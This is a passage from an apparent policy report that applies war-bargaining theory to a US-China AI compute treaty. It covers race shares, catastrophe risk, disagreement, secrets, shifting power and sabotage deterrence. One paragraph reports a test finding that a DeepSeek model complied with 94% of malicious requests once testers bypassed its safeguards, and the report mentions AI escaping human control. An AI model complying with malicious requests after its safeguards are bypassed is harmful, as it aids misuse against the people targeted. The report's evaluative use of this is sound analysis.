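The 75% and 25% risks in Gan's paper are assumptions. The 75% is a judgment about a full-speed takeoff, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adds 25% as a lower case. Gan states that the paper's inputs are "not estimates of national capabilities or catastrophe risk", so a government would be wrong to quote 75% as an expert forecast.

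The scenario still shows how an estimate could go wrong. In this worked example, a domestic rule capping each company's risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. An agreement with the same effect would remove 35 percentage points of risk, less than half the headline figure.

The model also puts three quarters of the danger in the final three months, which means about 2% a month for the first 15 months and nearly 30% a month afterwards. Officials who had watched the first year pass safely might lower their estimate just before the danger rose.

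Governments can test models for warning signs, but existing tests cover only part of the problem. Anthropic reports that CAISI found one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Officials can learn something about misuse from this result, but much less about whether a more capable system would escape human control.

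### What racing wastes

Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China in 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out government money, which Anthropic puts at tens of billions of dollars for AI and semiconductors, though it does not specify the period.

Most AI investment would be a poor measure of k, the cost of racing. A company that builds a data centre because customers will pay to use it would probably build it even without a foreign rival. Racing wastes money when it leads someone to duplicate research, buy equipment too early, pay for extra security or use an inferior supplier. Published investment totals do not separate these costs from ordinary business spending.

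OpenAI's accounts show how hard it is to separate spending caused by the race from other research spending. Phillips-Robins notes that the company used most of its compute in 2024 for research. Some of that research surely repeated what competitors were doing, but OpenAI also competes with Google and Anthropic, so a deal with China would save the duplicated work only if it restrained American companies from racing one another.

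The costs of self-reliance are easier to attribute to the rivalry, and China bears more of them. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Huawei's newest chip costs about 3.4 times as much as Nvidia's per unit of computing power, but about the same per unit of memory bandwidth, which matters more for some tasks. The United States gives up sales. Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips before Washington restricted them, according to Epoch AI.

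The size of k depends on the value of the prize. If American investment stayed at its 2025 level for five years and racing wasted a fifth of it, the waste would come to about $286 billion. For the United States, k would then be about 0.03 if the benefits of AI were worth $10 trillion to the two countries together, and less than 0.01 if they were worth $50 trillion.

People who expect AI to transform the world should not see wasted money as a strong reason for a treaty, because the benefits they expect are far larger than the waste. The waste matters more to people who expect modest benefits, since even a little duplicated spending would use up a noticeable share of them.

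### Sabotage and war

Governments have no measure of the risk of sabotage or war comparable to a chip count or even a large survey of researchers. Analysts can identify targets. Epoch AI worked out the size of the Horinger data centre partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment, and governments have better satellites. But analysts can't tell from a building's location whether anyone will attack it.

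A war in Taiwan would cut off chips to both the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates, using a model that includes a shock to Taiwan, that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply disruptions as the United States, which suggests that China would lose more from the shortage. The estimate does not measure casualties, destroyed infrastructure or the danger of nuclear escalation.

A government without a good forecast can still estimate how large the risk would have to be to matter. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of losing half the benefits to war would add at most about 0.025 to each side's k if the sides shared the loss equally.

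Governments should count only the danger that racing adds. China and the United States could still fight over Taiwan after signing a compute treaty, so counting the whole risk of war would overstate the treaty's benefit.

### Three estimates of the range

The following cases use the earlier formula, with an agreement that is safe and causes no delay.

| Case | A's race share (p) | Risk of catastrophe (q) | Cost to each side (k) | Shares of the benefits for A that both would accept |
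|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Moderate risk | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.67 to 0.87 |
| High risk | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.95 |

In the slow-diffusion case, the two sides have little reason to negotiate. A race would destroy only 0.08 of the benefits, so almost any drawback of an agreement could outweigh avoiding that loss. A three-year delay would do so at the 3% yearly discount used earlier. In the high-risk case, they could agree on almost any split and both be better off.

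No split works in both of the first two cases. For example, a share of 0.65 for A is slightly more than B would concede if diffusion is slow, and slightly less than A would accept if progress is faster and riskier. But governments can sign without deciding which case is true. If each thought the three cases equally likely, it could average what it would get from racing in each. A would then need a share of about 0.53 and B would concede up to 0.82, which leaves a wide range of splits that both would accept.

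Catastrophe risk matters most because it can change the width of the range from almost nothing to more than half the total, while race share only moves the range up or down. In the moderate case, raising the catastrophe risk q from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the least A will accept from 0.67 to 0.35. Lowering the race share p from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces it only to 0.49.

The follower has more reason to care about race share. The same change in p raises the least B will accept from 0.13 to 0.31, while the same change in q lowers it to 0.05. Chinese negotiators would therefore have good reason to contest p even if American negotiators cared mainly about safety. Plausible values of k make less difference than p or q, unless a government expects a serious war.

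Analysts know most about chips and least about catastrophe. Better chip counts would help negotiators set and check a quota, but would do little to show whether the quota was worth having.

### How Washington and Beijing see the race

American officials' view of the race has changed more than the evidence has. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that senior Biden administration officials worried that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting, decisive advantage. They restricted chip exports to keep China from reaching AGI. In this report's terms, they expected quick compounding and a large prize for coming first.

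The Trump administration still talks about winning, and its 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance". But several of its officials mean something else by winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined it as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", while AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI a distraction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. These statements suggest that the administration, at least in public, gives little weight to catastrophe when it assesses the race.

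Beijing's public documents come closer to the slow-diffusion case. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's broadest national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across the economy. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute in one project, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably need.

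Transformer's article argues that American companies have exaggerated the race, and this evidence suits its argument. But according to Anthropic, Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with and eventually surpass American forces. CSIS points to a powerful Communist Party commission on science and technology, created in 2023, and a network meant to pool computing power across the country. Beijing could expect AI to change the balance of military power without expecting a sudden leap to superintelligence.

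Either government might also have reason to understate its fears or ambitions in its public plans. But if their private views are close to their public ones, both governments see a race that is fairly safe and mostly about deployment. The bargaining range is then only a few percentage points wide, and a burdensome limit on compute would make little sense to either. Convincing evidence that a race could end in catastrophe might change that, but more accurate counts of Chinese chips would not.

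## What happens when the two sides' estimates differ?

The calculations so far used the same estimates for both sides, but real negotiators would bring their own. If the Americans judge the race by data centres and the Chinese by factories, each side will expect to do better in a race than the other thinks it would, and so will hold out for more in the talks.

### How much disagreement a deal can survive

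Let pA be A's estimate of its own race share, and pB be B's estimate of A's race share. A needs at least (1 − q)pA − k. B will let A have at most q + (1 − q)pB + k. Some split satisfies both only if A's minimum is no higher than B's maximum, which works out as:

(1 − q)(pA − pB) ≤ q + 2k

The right-hand side is the surplus from before. The left-hand side is the gap between the two estimates, scaled down because race shares matter only if the race ends without a catastrophe. With a 20% risk of catastrophe and costs of 0.05 each, the surplus is 0.30:

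| A's estimate of its race share | B's estimate of A's race share | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.65 | none |

A deal is possible here only if the two sides' estimates differ by no more than 0.375. If the risk of catastrophe is only 2%, that maximum falls to about 0.12, because there is much less surplus. Drawbacks in the agreement also lower the maximum. The earlier agreement, with a 5% risk and a delay that removes a fifth of the benefits, was worth only 0.06 more than a race, so a gap of more than 0.075 would rule it out.

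The two sides may also disagree about the danger. Suppose they agree on the race share p, but A puts the risk of catastrophe at qA and B puts it at qB. The width of the range is then p × qA + (1 − p) × qB + 2k. This can't fall below 2k, so disagreement about danger alone cannot rule out a safe, prompt agreement. The leader's estimate affects the width more. With a race share of 0.75, raising A's estimate by ten percentage points widens the range by 0.075, while the same increase in B's estimate widens it by 0.025.

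The two kinds of disagreement can combine to leave little room for a deal. Suppose A puts its race share at 0.85 and B puts it at 0.60. If A thinks the risk is 5% and B thinks it is 30%, the range is only about 0.01 wide. If their risk estimates are swapped, the range is 0.125 wide. A confident leader that sees little danger is therefore the hardest to reach a treaty with, and American officials' public statements come fairly close to that position.

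### Shared unknowns and secrets

Fearon considers three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win a war. Their leaders might believe their own patriotic rhetoric, their analysts might read a complicated situation differently, or each government might know things the other does not. He counts only the last as fully rational, following the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate.

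Much of the disagreement over AI is of the second kind. Nobody has secret knowledge of how a superintelligent system would behave, and both governments can read the same research. Shared evidence could in principle bring their estimates together, though it might take a long time. Baliga and Sjöström point out that before the First World War, British leaders expected to win because of their finances, while German leaders expected to win because of their military technology and strategy. Each side could know the other's strengths and still disagree about which would decide the war.

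Secrets are harder to deal with because the side that holds them can gain by lying. Delaney notes that outsiders can hardly tell what algorithms a data centre runs, and that this will get worse as developers keep their best models internal for longer. A government could claim to have an unreleased model far better than anything public in order to win a larger share. It could also hide a real advance for fear of theft or attack.

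Each government also knows better than the other how likely it thinks a race is to end in catastrophe. If it admits that it thinks the risk is high, it lowers the share it can credibly demand. If A puts the risk at 20% but persuades B that it believes 2%, the smallest share A appears willing to accept rises from 0.55 to about 0.69. Both governments could therefore play down the danger in public while worrying about it in private, and each might conclude that the other had no interest in a treaty.

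The two sides may not be able to resolve the difference by telling each other the truth, because each has reason to doubt what the other says. In Fearon's model, if B loses nothing by announcing what it would fight over, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, unless A picks its demands at random. B would always choose the announcement that got it the most, so A learns nothing from it. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German state secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

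Sometimes a government can't correct its rival's estimate without weakening its own position. Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but explaining this to the Russians would have given them time to prepare.

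### Why an uninformed side may gamble

Suppose again that B knows only that A's minimum share lies between 0.45 and 0.65, with every value equally likely. B's best offer depends on what B expects from a race. If a race is worth 0.15 to B, its best offer is 0.65, which lets it keep 0.35 for certain. If a race is worth 0.25 to B, its best offer is 0.60. B then has a three in four chance of keeping 0.40 and a one in four chance of getting 0.25 from a race, which averages about 0.36. If a race is worth 0.35 to B, its best offer is 0.55, and A will refuse it half the time.

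One side may knowingly risk a race even though it could make an offer that the other would certainly accept. The less a government fears a race, the more it gains from bargaining hard. In the 1921 naval talks, the Americans largely avoided this problem by reading Japan's instructions to its negotiators.

Baliga and Sjöström's remedy for secret costs is a mediator who proposes shares in proportion to strength, which doesn't work when strength itself is secret. Suppose B's race share is 0.6 if it has made a secret advance in algorithms and 0.2 if it hasn't. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B has made the advance. B knows whether it has but cannot prove it.

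With a 20% risk of catastrophe, A can give B the share it would need if it had the advance. That share is 0.43, which leaves A with 0.57, more than the 0.49 or so it expects from a race. With a 2% risk, B would need about 0.54. That leaves A with 0.46, less than the 0.62 or so it expects from a race, so A will refuse to give that much to everyone who claims to be strong.

A could try to offer B more only when B really is strong. But if B risked nothing by claiming to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim. The claim therefore has to carry some risk of a race, which a truly strong B minds less. Adapting Baliga and Sjöström's formula to these numbers gives at least a 19% chance of a race under every possible bargaining procedure. Better diplomats could not lower that minimum unless B found a way to prove how strong it was.

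### Proving strength by taking risks

A government can make its claims more believable by doing something a weaker government would not dare to do. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, forming alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would embarrass leaders who broke them. In an AI race, a government might start a very large training project or publicly refuse to accept less than a certain ratio of chips.

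Such a signal may have to carry a high risk of starting a race to be credible. Suppose a race is worth 0.25 to a strong B and 0.05 to a weak one, and A offers 0.30 to a B that has shown its strength and 0.20 to one that has not. If B can show strength only by risking a race, a weak B will copy a strong one unless the chance of a race is above 40%. At 40%, a strong B still expects 0.28 from taking the risk, more than the 0.25 it would get by racing.

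A government could also show that it would keep to a limit by giving up a profitable training run first. This would show that it values restraint, but a rival could equally take it as a sign that the project was failing.

### What a race reveals

In some models of war, the results of battles bring the two sides' estimates together and make a settlement possible. Baliga and Sjöström explain that this can happen quickly if a side's secret is how much it minds fighting. If the secret is its military strength, the war may have to last a long time, because a weak side that could win a generous settlement early would pretend to be strong. They note that two years after Russia attacked Ukraine, people still disagreed sharply about how that war would end.

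Events in an AI race would also inform both sides, such as a new model's performance or a factory's failure to make enough memory chips. These events are less informative than battles because a developer chooses what to release and when.

As the surplus shrinks during a race, a deal is possible only if the two sides disagree less. In the earlier five-year example, the largest gap that still allows a deal falls from 0.375 at the start to 0.29 after one year without a catastrophe, 0.21 after two and 0.14 after three. If the two sides start 0.4 apart, a year of racing helps only if it cuts the disagreement by more than a quarter. If most of the danger comes at the end, as in Gan's scenario, the surplus would last longer and the sides could learn more before it was too late.

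### Does knowing the rival's strength make a race safer?

Information affects how dangerous a race is as well as whether a deal is possible. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them.

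A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| Weight of capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

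In every row, the teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. Negotiators can hardly arrange that, because large developers test their own models constantly. The useful comparison is therefore between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on both enmity and the importance of skill. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks, but it wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the rival is close behind. As skill becomes more important, two weak teams become rare faster than two close ones, so secrecy becomes the safer condition.

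In this model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, measures how strongly a small lead in the final score affects the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

They find that public knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer at m = 6. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so the reduced competition outweighs the corner-cutting.

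Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping to make the United States give way. American officials could not check the claim, feared that they were behind and built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik sped up American work for the opposite reason. Its launch showed publicly that a rival was close, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. Each case fits what the theory predicts for its conditions, but there is only one case for each set of conditions, and Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

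A large known gap may not make a very hostile laggard more cautious. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile laggard avoids using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier model of this kind, a larger gap raised the risk when enmity was high.

Whether disclosure is wise therefore depends on how much a small lead matters. If AI spreads slowly and a few months' lead decides little, governments can compare capabilities fairly safely. If a small lead could become permanent, telling two close rivals how close they are might start the most dangerous phase of the race. But neither model includes an agreement. A limit that already stops both sides from cutting corners on safety would remove much of that danger, so governments should agree to at least a temporary freeze before they compare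 their best models.

### Which remedies fit which disagreement

Estimates of China's share of the two countries' combined compute ranged from about 7% to 24%, depending on the method. If each side chose the estimate that suited it and assumed that a country's share of the benefits equals its share of compute, they would differ by 17 percentage points. A deal could survive that gap if the risk of catastrophe were 20%, but not if it were 2%. Disclosed and verified chip counts would close the gap, but the two sides could still disagree about how much a chip is worth compared with a factory.

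Governments may still refuse to disclose facts that they could prove. Saddam Hussein hid whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction both in the early 1990s, when it had them, and in the late 1990s, when it didn't. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that he first feared Iraq would be attacked if it was known to be armed, and later wanted enemies to suspect that it had weapons. A country that refuses to declare its chips therefore doesn't necessarily have more than it admits. It may refuse because revealing where they are would be a security risk.

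Joint risk assessments and incident reports give both sides evidence about the danger, which can widen the bargaining range even if they still disagree. Suppose racing carries either a 2% or a 50% risk of catastrophe. A gives the higher figure a 10% chance of being right and B gives it 60%, so their overall risk estimates are about 7% and 31%. Then both learn of an incident that is five times as likely if the higher figure is right. Their estimates rise to about 19% and 44%. They still differ by about as much as before, but with a race share of 0.75, the bargaining range has widened from 0.23 to 0.35.

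Reassuring evidence would shrink the range in the same way, so expecting a treaty is not enough reason to support joint assessments. Incident reports are also easy to misread, because a country that reports many incidents may have worse systems or just better monitoring. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September would be more useful for this purpose if they jointly defined what counts as an incident. A joint assessment should publish experiments and test results, because a government has reason to skew any probability it announces.

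Neutral evaluators could test both countries' unreleased models and reveal only part of what they found. Baliga and Sjöström describe research showing that a mediator who keeps the parties' messages secret can reduce the risk of war, because neither side can use what the other confided to decide when to attack. Similarly, an evaluator could report that both sides were below a ceiling, or recommend a split, without revealing that they were only weeks apart. But it could test only the models it received. The most experienced government testers are also American and British, so Beijing would probably want its own experts present.

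If the sides cannot agree now, they can make the terms depend on a later finding. In the case with no range, A puts its race share at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.5. A needs 0.67 and B will concede only 0.65. They could agree that A will get 0.75 if American systems prove much more productive than Chinese ones over the next two years, and 0.55 if not. A thinks there is a 90% chance of the first result, so it expects to get 0.73. B thinks there is a 30% chance, so it expects to concede 0.61. Both would sign, because A expects more than it needs and B expects to concede less than its limit.

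Such terms need a measure that neither side can manipulate. A test that rewarded the more capable country would restart the competition that the agreement was meant to stop, and without a race, no one can observe who would have won. Negotiators could use the output of chip factories or the productivity of existing models as rough substitutes. The losing side must also revise its estimate enough to stay in the agreement. If A ends up with 0.55, it will stay only if it now puts its race share at 0.75 or less. If A ends up with 0.75, B will stay only if it has raised its estimate of A's race share from 0.5 to at least 0.625.

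## Can an agreement hold while the balance of power is shifting?

Two governments could agree on every estimate and still fail to reach a deal because both expect their relative positions in the race to change. The side that is losing ground will want assurance about what it will get in ten years, and the side that is gaining cannot make a binding promise.

In Powell's general form of this problem, two sides divide a stream of benefits that arrives over many years. At any point, either side can fight to lock in its expected share of all future benefits, though fighting destroys some of them. The two sides can divide this year's benefits now, but nobody can enforce their promises about later years. A side that expects to grow stronger has to persuade its rival not to fight in the meantime, but most of what it can offer is promises that it will do better to break once it is stronger. The rival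 can foresee this and may fight while it still has the advantage.

### The base example over two periods

In the AI case, starting an all-out race takes the place of fighting. In the base example, a race is worth 0.55 to A and 0.15 to B. Suppose the present period accounts for 0.10 of the total benefits and the later period for 0.90. Both sides expect A's race share to fall from 0.75 to a lower figure, p′, if they delay the race until the later period. The risk of catastrophe stays at 20%, and the cost of racing stays proportional to the remaining benefits.

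1. If A races now, it gets 0.55.
2. The most B can give A in the present period is all of it, or 0.10.
3. A therefore needs at least 0.45 from the later period, which is half of the 0.90 available then.
4. Once B is stronger, it can hold A down to what A would get from a race at that point, which is 0.8p′ − 0.05 of what is left.
5. That is at least half only if p′ is at least 0.6875.

If both sides expect A's race share to fall below about 0.69, A will race now. Suppose they expect it to fall to 0.60. A would get about 0.49 by waiting, compared with 0.55 by racing now. B loses far more from the race than A gains, because it ends up with 0.15 instead of about 0.51. B would be willing to promise A a larger share of the later benefits, but A has no reason to believe that promise.

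The result depends on who gets the later surplus. If A could still claim half of it, A's later share would be 0.8p′ + 0.10, and the deal would survive until p′ fell below 0.50. Powell asks when bargaining is certain to fail, so he lets the declining side keep the whole later surplus, which lowers the threshold to about 0.31. At that point, B's payoff from racing has risen from 0.15 to 0.45, an increase equal to the surplus of 0.30. This matches Powell's general rule that a deal must fail when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus.

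The table shows how far A's race share can fall before A prefers to race at once.

| Worth of the present period | B later takes the whole surplus | They later split the surplus | A later keeps the whole surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the total | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Most of the benefits of advanced AI lie in the future, so the top row is probably the most realistic. B has little to offer today that could make up for what A stands to lose later.

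A is more patient when the race is more dangerous. With a 50% risk of catastrophe and the present period worth 10%, the threshold in the first column falls to 0.60. With a 2% risk, it rises to about 0.71.

Only the fall caused by waiting matters here, because A's race share of 0.75 already allows for any catching up B would do during a race that started today. A has a reason to race early only if B would gain more ground under the agreement than in a race. A compute limit could easily have that effect, since it would restrict A's use of its chips while B built factories and studied published algorithms.

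### A slow decline is easier to survive

The deal fails if A's power falls from 0.75 to 0.60 in one step, but it holds if the same fall happens in three steps of 0.05. Suppose each of the first three periods is worth 0.10 of the total. B can keep A from racing by giving it 91% of the benefits in the first period, 83% in the second and 75% in the third. After that, A gets 43%, which is what it would get by racing. In total A receives exactly 0.55, so it never does better by racing.

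An agreement may hold only if power shifts very slowly. If benefits arrive evenly and governments value them 3% less for each year they wait, one year's benefits are worth only about 3% of the total. In the base example, A's race share could then fall by only about 1.7 percentage points in the first year without breaking the agreement, if B later took the whole surplus.

Plan A would cut the American share of the two countries' compute from 91% to 64% over roughly a decade, or about 2.7 points a year. If race shares followed compute shares, the United States would tolerate a fall of only about 1.2 points in the first year at a 20% risk of catastrophe, and about 2.6 points at a 40% risk. The plan relies on cold storage to keep the American race share from falling along with the American quota. It therefore depends on the old ratio returning after a breakdown, which Davidson doubts would happen.

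### Compute is both the prize and a source of power

A government that gains compute earns more money and builds better AI, so it can demand more at the next negotiation. Fearon (1996) modeled this problem with territory in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Each year, one state proposes a division of the land, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much land the two held the year before.

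Fearon found that even when each concession leads to another demand, there is no war as long as small transfers of land change the odds of victory only slightly. The stronger state takes a little at a time, never enough for the weaker state to go to war over. Suppose a state values next year at 95% of this year, and in a war it would lose the equivalent of four years' use of the whole territory. If land had no effect on military strength, its rival could demand 20% of the territory at once. If the chance of victory equals the share of land held, the rival can take only 1% a year. A state that knows concessions weaken it will concede much less at a time, but in this example it still ends up with nothing.

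Where the process ends depends on how steeply power rises with resources. In one of Fearon's formulas, a state's chance of winning is xᵃ / (xᵃ + (1 − x)ᵃ), where x is its share of the resources. If a is ½, a side with three times its rival's compute has a 63% chance of winning, the same split as under Gan's assumption that research is proportional to the square root of compute. If a is 2, its chance is 90%.

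In the first case, concessions tend to produce a stable, roughly equal division. The smaller side pushes for changes because its strength exceeds its holdings. China, with about a tenth of American compute, would be in that position. In the second case, the side that starts ahead can end up with nearly everything, and the other side accepts each step because resisting would be worse. A compute treaty could therefore remain in force while one country slowly came to dominate the other.

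In Fearon's model, war becomes possible when a small concession makes power jump, as conceding a mountain pass or the Golan Heights might. If the states are patient enough, a jump of any size can lead to war, because war's one-time losses are tiny compared with its permanent results. Powell objects that this follows from treating the losses as one-time. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the jump must be at least d / (1 − d) to make fighting certain. Applied to AI, a race that destroys 30% of the benefits would need a jump of about 43 percentage points, and one that destroys 8% would need about nine.

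AI might produce a sudden jump in power if a certain amount of compute, or a single missing technique, allowed AI systems to do research on their own. Negotiators should find out where such thresholds might lie before they agree to raise any quota, because an otherwise harmless increase could be intolerable if it crossed one.

### Bargaining over the shift itself

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't just agree to rise less. In his model, two states bargain over territory and over separate military resources that determine who would win a war. They never fight, however large the shift in power would have been, because the rising state can give up enough of those resources to keep its future demands modest.

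This works in the base example too. B expects A's race share to fall to 0.60, which would make A race. B could prevent this by giving up enough planned chip production to hold A's share at 0.70. A would then get at least 0.56 by waiting, and B would get about 0.44, nearly three times what it could expect from a race.

Chadefaux gives examples of states doing this. In the 18th century the French minister Choiseul kept the navy at two thirds of Britain's size to avoid provoking an attack. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria after 1769, Russia helped restore the balance by letting Austria take part of Poland. He also argues that states often hold back from conquests and weapons programmes that would alarm others, so many large shifts in power never happen. This is plausible but hard to test, because such restraint leaves few records.

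The closest precedent for compute is the European Coal and Steel Community of 1951. France and Germany put two industries essential to war under a common High Authority, so that war would become "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The Authority could fine offenders but had no force to collect the fines. Its monitoring gave early warning, and its precise rules made a sustained violation hard to explain as an accident. Germany's economy could keep growing under the arrangement. But France and Germany also wanted a common market, whereas Washington and Beijing are trying to depend on each other less.

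Chadefaux's solution can fail in several ways. The most important for AI is that the things that give a state power may also benefit it in other ways. He notes that China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. Similarly, a data centre can serve hospitals as well as weapons laboratories.

Chadefaux and Fearon both study a case in which the same resource provides benefits and power. Fearon finds that smooth changes never lead to war, but Chadefaux shows that this finding depends on both states valuing the future equally. A rising state has to compensate its rival early and recover the loss later. If it cares much less about later years than its rival does, it will refuse, and the rival may fight.

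Chadefaux suggests that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, so a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy would be the most dangerous pair. A growing American lead would fit that description better than a Chinese recovery. But he admits that patience is very hard to measure, so this is only weak evidence about either country.

Third countries can also make an agreement harder to sustain. A state that weakens itself to reassure one rival becomes weaker against everyone else. China might be willing to cap its chips in a deal with Washington but unwilling to fall behind India, which is one reason to extend the limits to other countries.

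Domestic politics can also defeat a bargain over power. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed the London naval treaty in 1930, which many on the Japanese right saw as treason, and he was the target of an assassination attempt that year. Powell adds that leaders may prefer conflict because it keeps them in office. Suppose A's leader gets 80% of the country's gains while in office and 20% after leaving. Suppose also that the leader has a 90% chance of staying in office with a race and a 40% chance with a treaty. Racing is then worth about 0.41 to the leader. Even if B offered A the most it could concede, 0.85, the treaty would be worth only about 0.37 to the leader, who would therefore prefer to race even though the country would be better off signing.

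### Factories, leaks and compounding progress

**Chip production** suits Chadefaux's solution best. Factories take years to build, and a government can agree to delay one or to buy chips from the other side instead. If Chinese production is the main reason the American lead will shrink, the two governments have something specific to bargain over.

**Algorithms** suit it badly, because nobody can give back knowledge. Chadefaux's partial answer is that intangible sources of power, such as skill or morale, usually multiply the effect of material ones, so a state can offset an increase in one by reducing the other. If a stolen algorithm makes each of B's chips three times as productive, B could in principle cancel the gain by giving up two thirds of its chips.

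Without such an adjustment, a leak can shift power quickly. Suppose A has ten times B's compute and each side's race share is proportional to the square root of its effective compute. If a leak cuts A's effective advantage to 3.3 to one, A's race share falls from 0.76 to 0.65. In the two-period example, A would race if it expected its share to fall from 0.76 to below about 0.70. Expecting such a leak would therefore give A the same reason to race as expecting a new Chinese chip factory, but with far less to inspect or negotiate over. Publishing algorithms, as Plan A does, removes the surprise of a leak but causes the same loss of advantage.

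**Compounding progress** reverses the roles, because the laggard is now the side in decline. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the progress takes only three months. On the earlier assumptions about the value of time, A could offer B everything that arrives in those three months, and B would still prefer to race if it expected its race share to fall by even one percentage point. Annual meetings would be too slow to keep up, so an agreement would have to stop both sides before the fast phase began.

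### Attacking before it is too late

A declining side can also attack. Delaney's argument for pre-emptive war is based on why states keep treaties. A state that breaks one usually loses trade and military cooperation, but a country with a decisive advantage would no longer need to care about losing either.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose turning this danger into a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly or by cyberattack and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Fear of sabotage would then keep each state from trying, even if the states did not trust one another.

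Deterrence by sabotage works only if a rival recognises a bid for dominance in time. One of Delaney's readers expects even very advanced AI to look mainly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that grow too gradually to alarm anyone. If so, war is less likely than Delaney fears, but rivals are also less likely to carry out the sabotage on which deterrence depends. Sabotage also may not change who wins, because destroying a data centre delays the developer but leaves it with its algorithms.

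A more serious problem arises when one side is about to lose its opportunity to attack. In the earlier example, B could expect 0.25 from sabotaging A's data centres and 0.15 from racing. Suppose A is moving its data centres underground, where B will soon be unable to reach them. Even if A offers B the whole present period, worth 0.10, B needs another 0.15 from the later period to match its payoff from sabotage. That is about 17% of the later period's value. Once B can no longer attack, A can leave it only its race payoff of 15%, so B attacks now, even though its race share has not changed. A treaty that relies on mutual vulnerability therefore has to forbid such construction, and there is a case for placing data centres within a rival's reach.

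An advantage to striking first has a similar effect. As Powell explains, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, in effect giving up some power. If war would destroy 30% of the benefits, peace becomes impossible once striking first improves a side's chance of winning by more than about 43 percentage points over being struck first. AI-assisted cyberattacks that could disable most of a rival's chips in an hour might come close to that threshold. Dispersed backups would help, provided both sides had them.

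Permanent deterrence also costs money. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that keeping up with the Soviet threat indefinitely would "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell treats this cost as a separate cause of war, because a state that could deter its rival may attack anyway to stop paying for deterrence. A halt lasting decades could create the same temptation if each side had to stay ready to destroy the other's data centres.

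Scholars disagree widely about how likely a preventive war over AI is. Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who consider it most likely. Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive advanced AI, and a rival that agrees with him has much less reason to risk such a war.

### Can the leader promise restraint?

If the laggard mainly fears what the leader would do after winning, the leader could address that fear directly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might show that it would not threaten other countries' survival even if advanced AI made doing so easy. They say governments should weigh restraint against the alternatives, but do not claim it is the best option.

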